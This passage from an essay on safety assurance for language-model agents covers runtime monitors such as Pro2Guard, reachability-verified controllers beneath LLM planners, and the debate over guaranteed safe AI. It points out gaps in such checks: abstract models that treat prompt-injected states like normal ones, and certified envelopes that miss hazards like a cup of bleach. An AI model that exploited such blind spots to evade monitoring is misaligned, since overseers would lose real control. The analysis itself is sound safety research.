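More data reduces this error, but a learned model still treats all situations in an abstract state alike, while the agent reacts to the full text. For example, the model uses the same "editing" state after a normal request and after a prompt injection, though the agent may behave very differently in the two cases. To be certain of covering the agent's behaviour, the engineer would have to include every transition that the tools permit, and the resulting bound would again come from the interface.

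*Pro2Guard* (2025) monitors agents at runtime using a model of transition probabilities learned from recorded runs. During a run, it estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state and intervenes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. In tests with agents that control a robot, it intervened early in up to 93.6 percent of the unsafe tasks when the threshold was low. In driving scenarios, it predicted all traffic violations and collisions, some more than 38 seconds ahead. These warnings are useful, but their reliability is statistical and depends on future runs resembling the recorded ones.

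### A verified controller beneath the planner

In robotics, a language model can choose the goals and leave the motion to a small controller. Reachability analysis then works much as before, with the planner's choice as one more uncertain input. Take the halving system, but let a planner choose a target $r_k$ at every step, so that the state moves halfway towards it:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.5r_k.$$

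If code clips the target to $[-1, 1]$, a state in that range stays there forever. The proof holds for any planner because it relies only on the clipped range. If a neural controller replaced the formula, tools such as CORA or POLAR could compute the reachable sets, as long as they can handle the plant.

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) let a language model give a robot low-level commands to reach a goal. A safety layer uses recorded motion data instead of equations to compute where those commands could take the robot. In navigation tests, it could intercept dangerous commands. The guarantee depends on a correct bound on the noise in the data, but an engineer can measure and bound a robot's motion, and the method needs no enclosure of the language model itself.

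This is the most direct way to use certified envelopes in a system with a language model. It protects only against hazards that the state variables describe, such as collisions. If the planner tells a robot arm to hand someone a cup of bleach instead of water, the arm can stay within its certified envelope while doing so, because the state variables don't include what is in the cup. To rule this out, the analysis would need to model the cup's contents and what people do with them.

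### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether anyone can build such models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Closed-loop reachability analysis has the same structure, with the plant's equations as the world model and the unsafe set as the specification.

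Under the proposal, a powerful AI could design a smaller controller or write a plan, and the verifier would check only that controller or plan, so no tool would have to bound the outputs of a giant network. This avoids the randomness of generated text and most of the problems caused by the network's size, but the verifier would still need a model of the environment.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that adequate models are available. He argues that a proof concerns symbols, so at best it gives guarantees about a rough approximation of the physical world over short periods. The threats that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. The starting conditions are also hard to measure precisely enough, and he doesn't expect AI to remove these limits soon.

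Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered such objections in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a guarantee doesn't require a complete model of the world, only one that is good enough for a particular use. The model can include explicit uncertainty instead of being presented as exact.

Both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its model, but they disagree about how many important problems have a model that is cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to prove something. For cruise control, a model with a small bound on the disturbance meets both requirements. For an agent that writes to strangers, a cautious model has to allow for people replying with anything and doing anything with what they receive. That model is true, but little can be proved from it beyond the interface-level bounds. Proving a stronger claim, such as that no recipient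 will run an attached program, requires an assumption about people that no equation supports. The proposal therefore looks much more promising for power grids or factory robots than for agents with open access to the internet.

AI could make the method easier to extend by doing more of the work, and there is already some evidence that it can help build the verifier. Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second among 13 tools in the 2026 competition, with no answers counted as incorrect. But a verifier's mistakes can be found using other tools and valid counterexamples, while the only comparable way to check a model of how people will respond to an agent is to watch what they do after the agent has acted.
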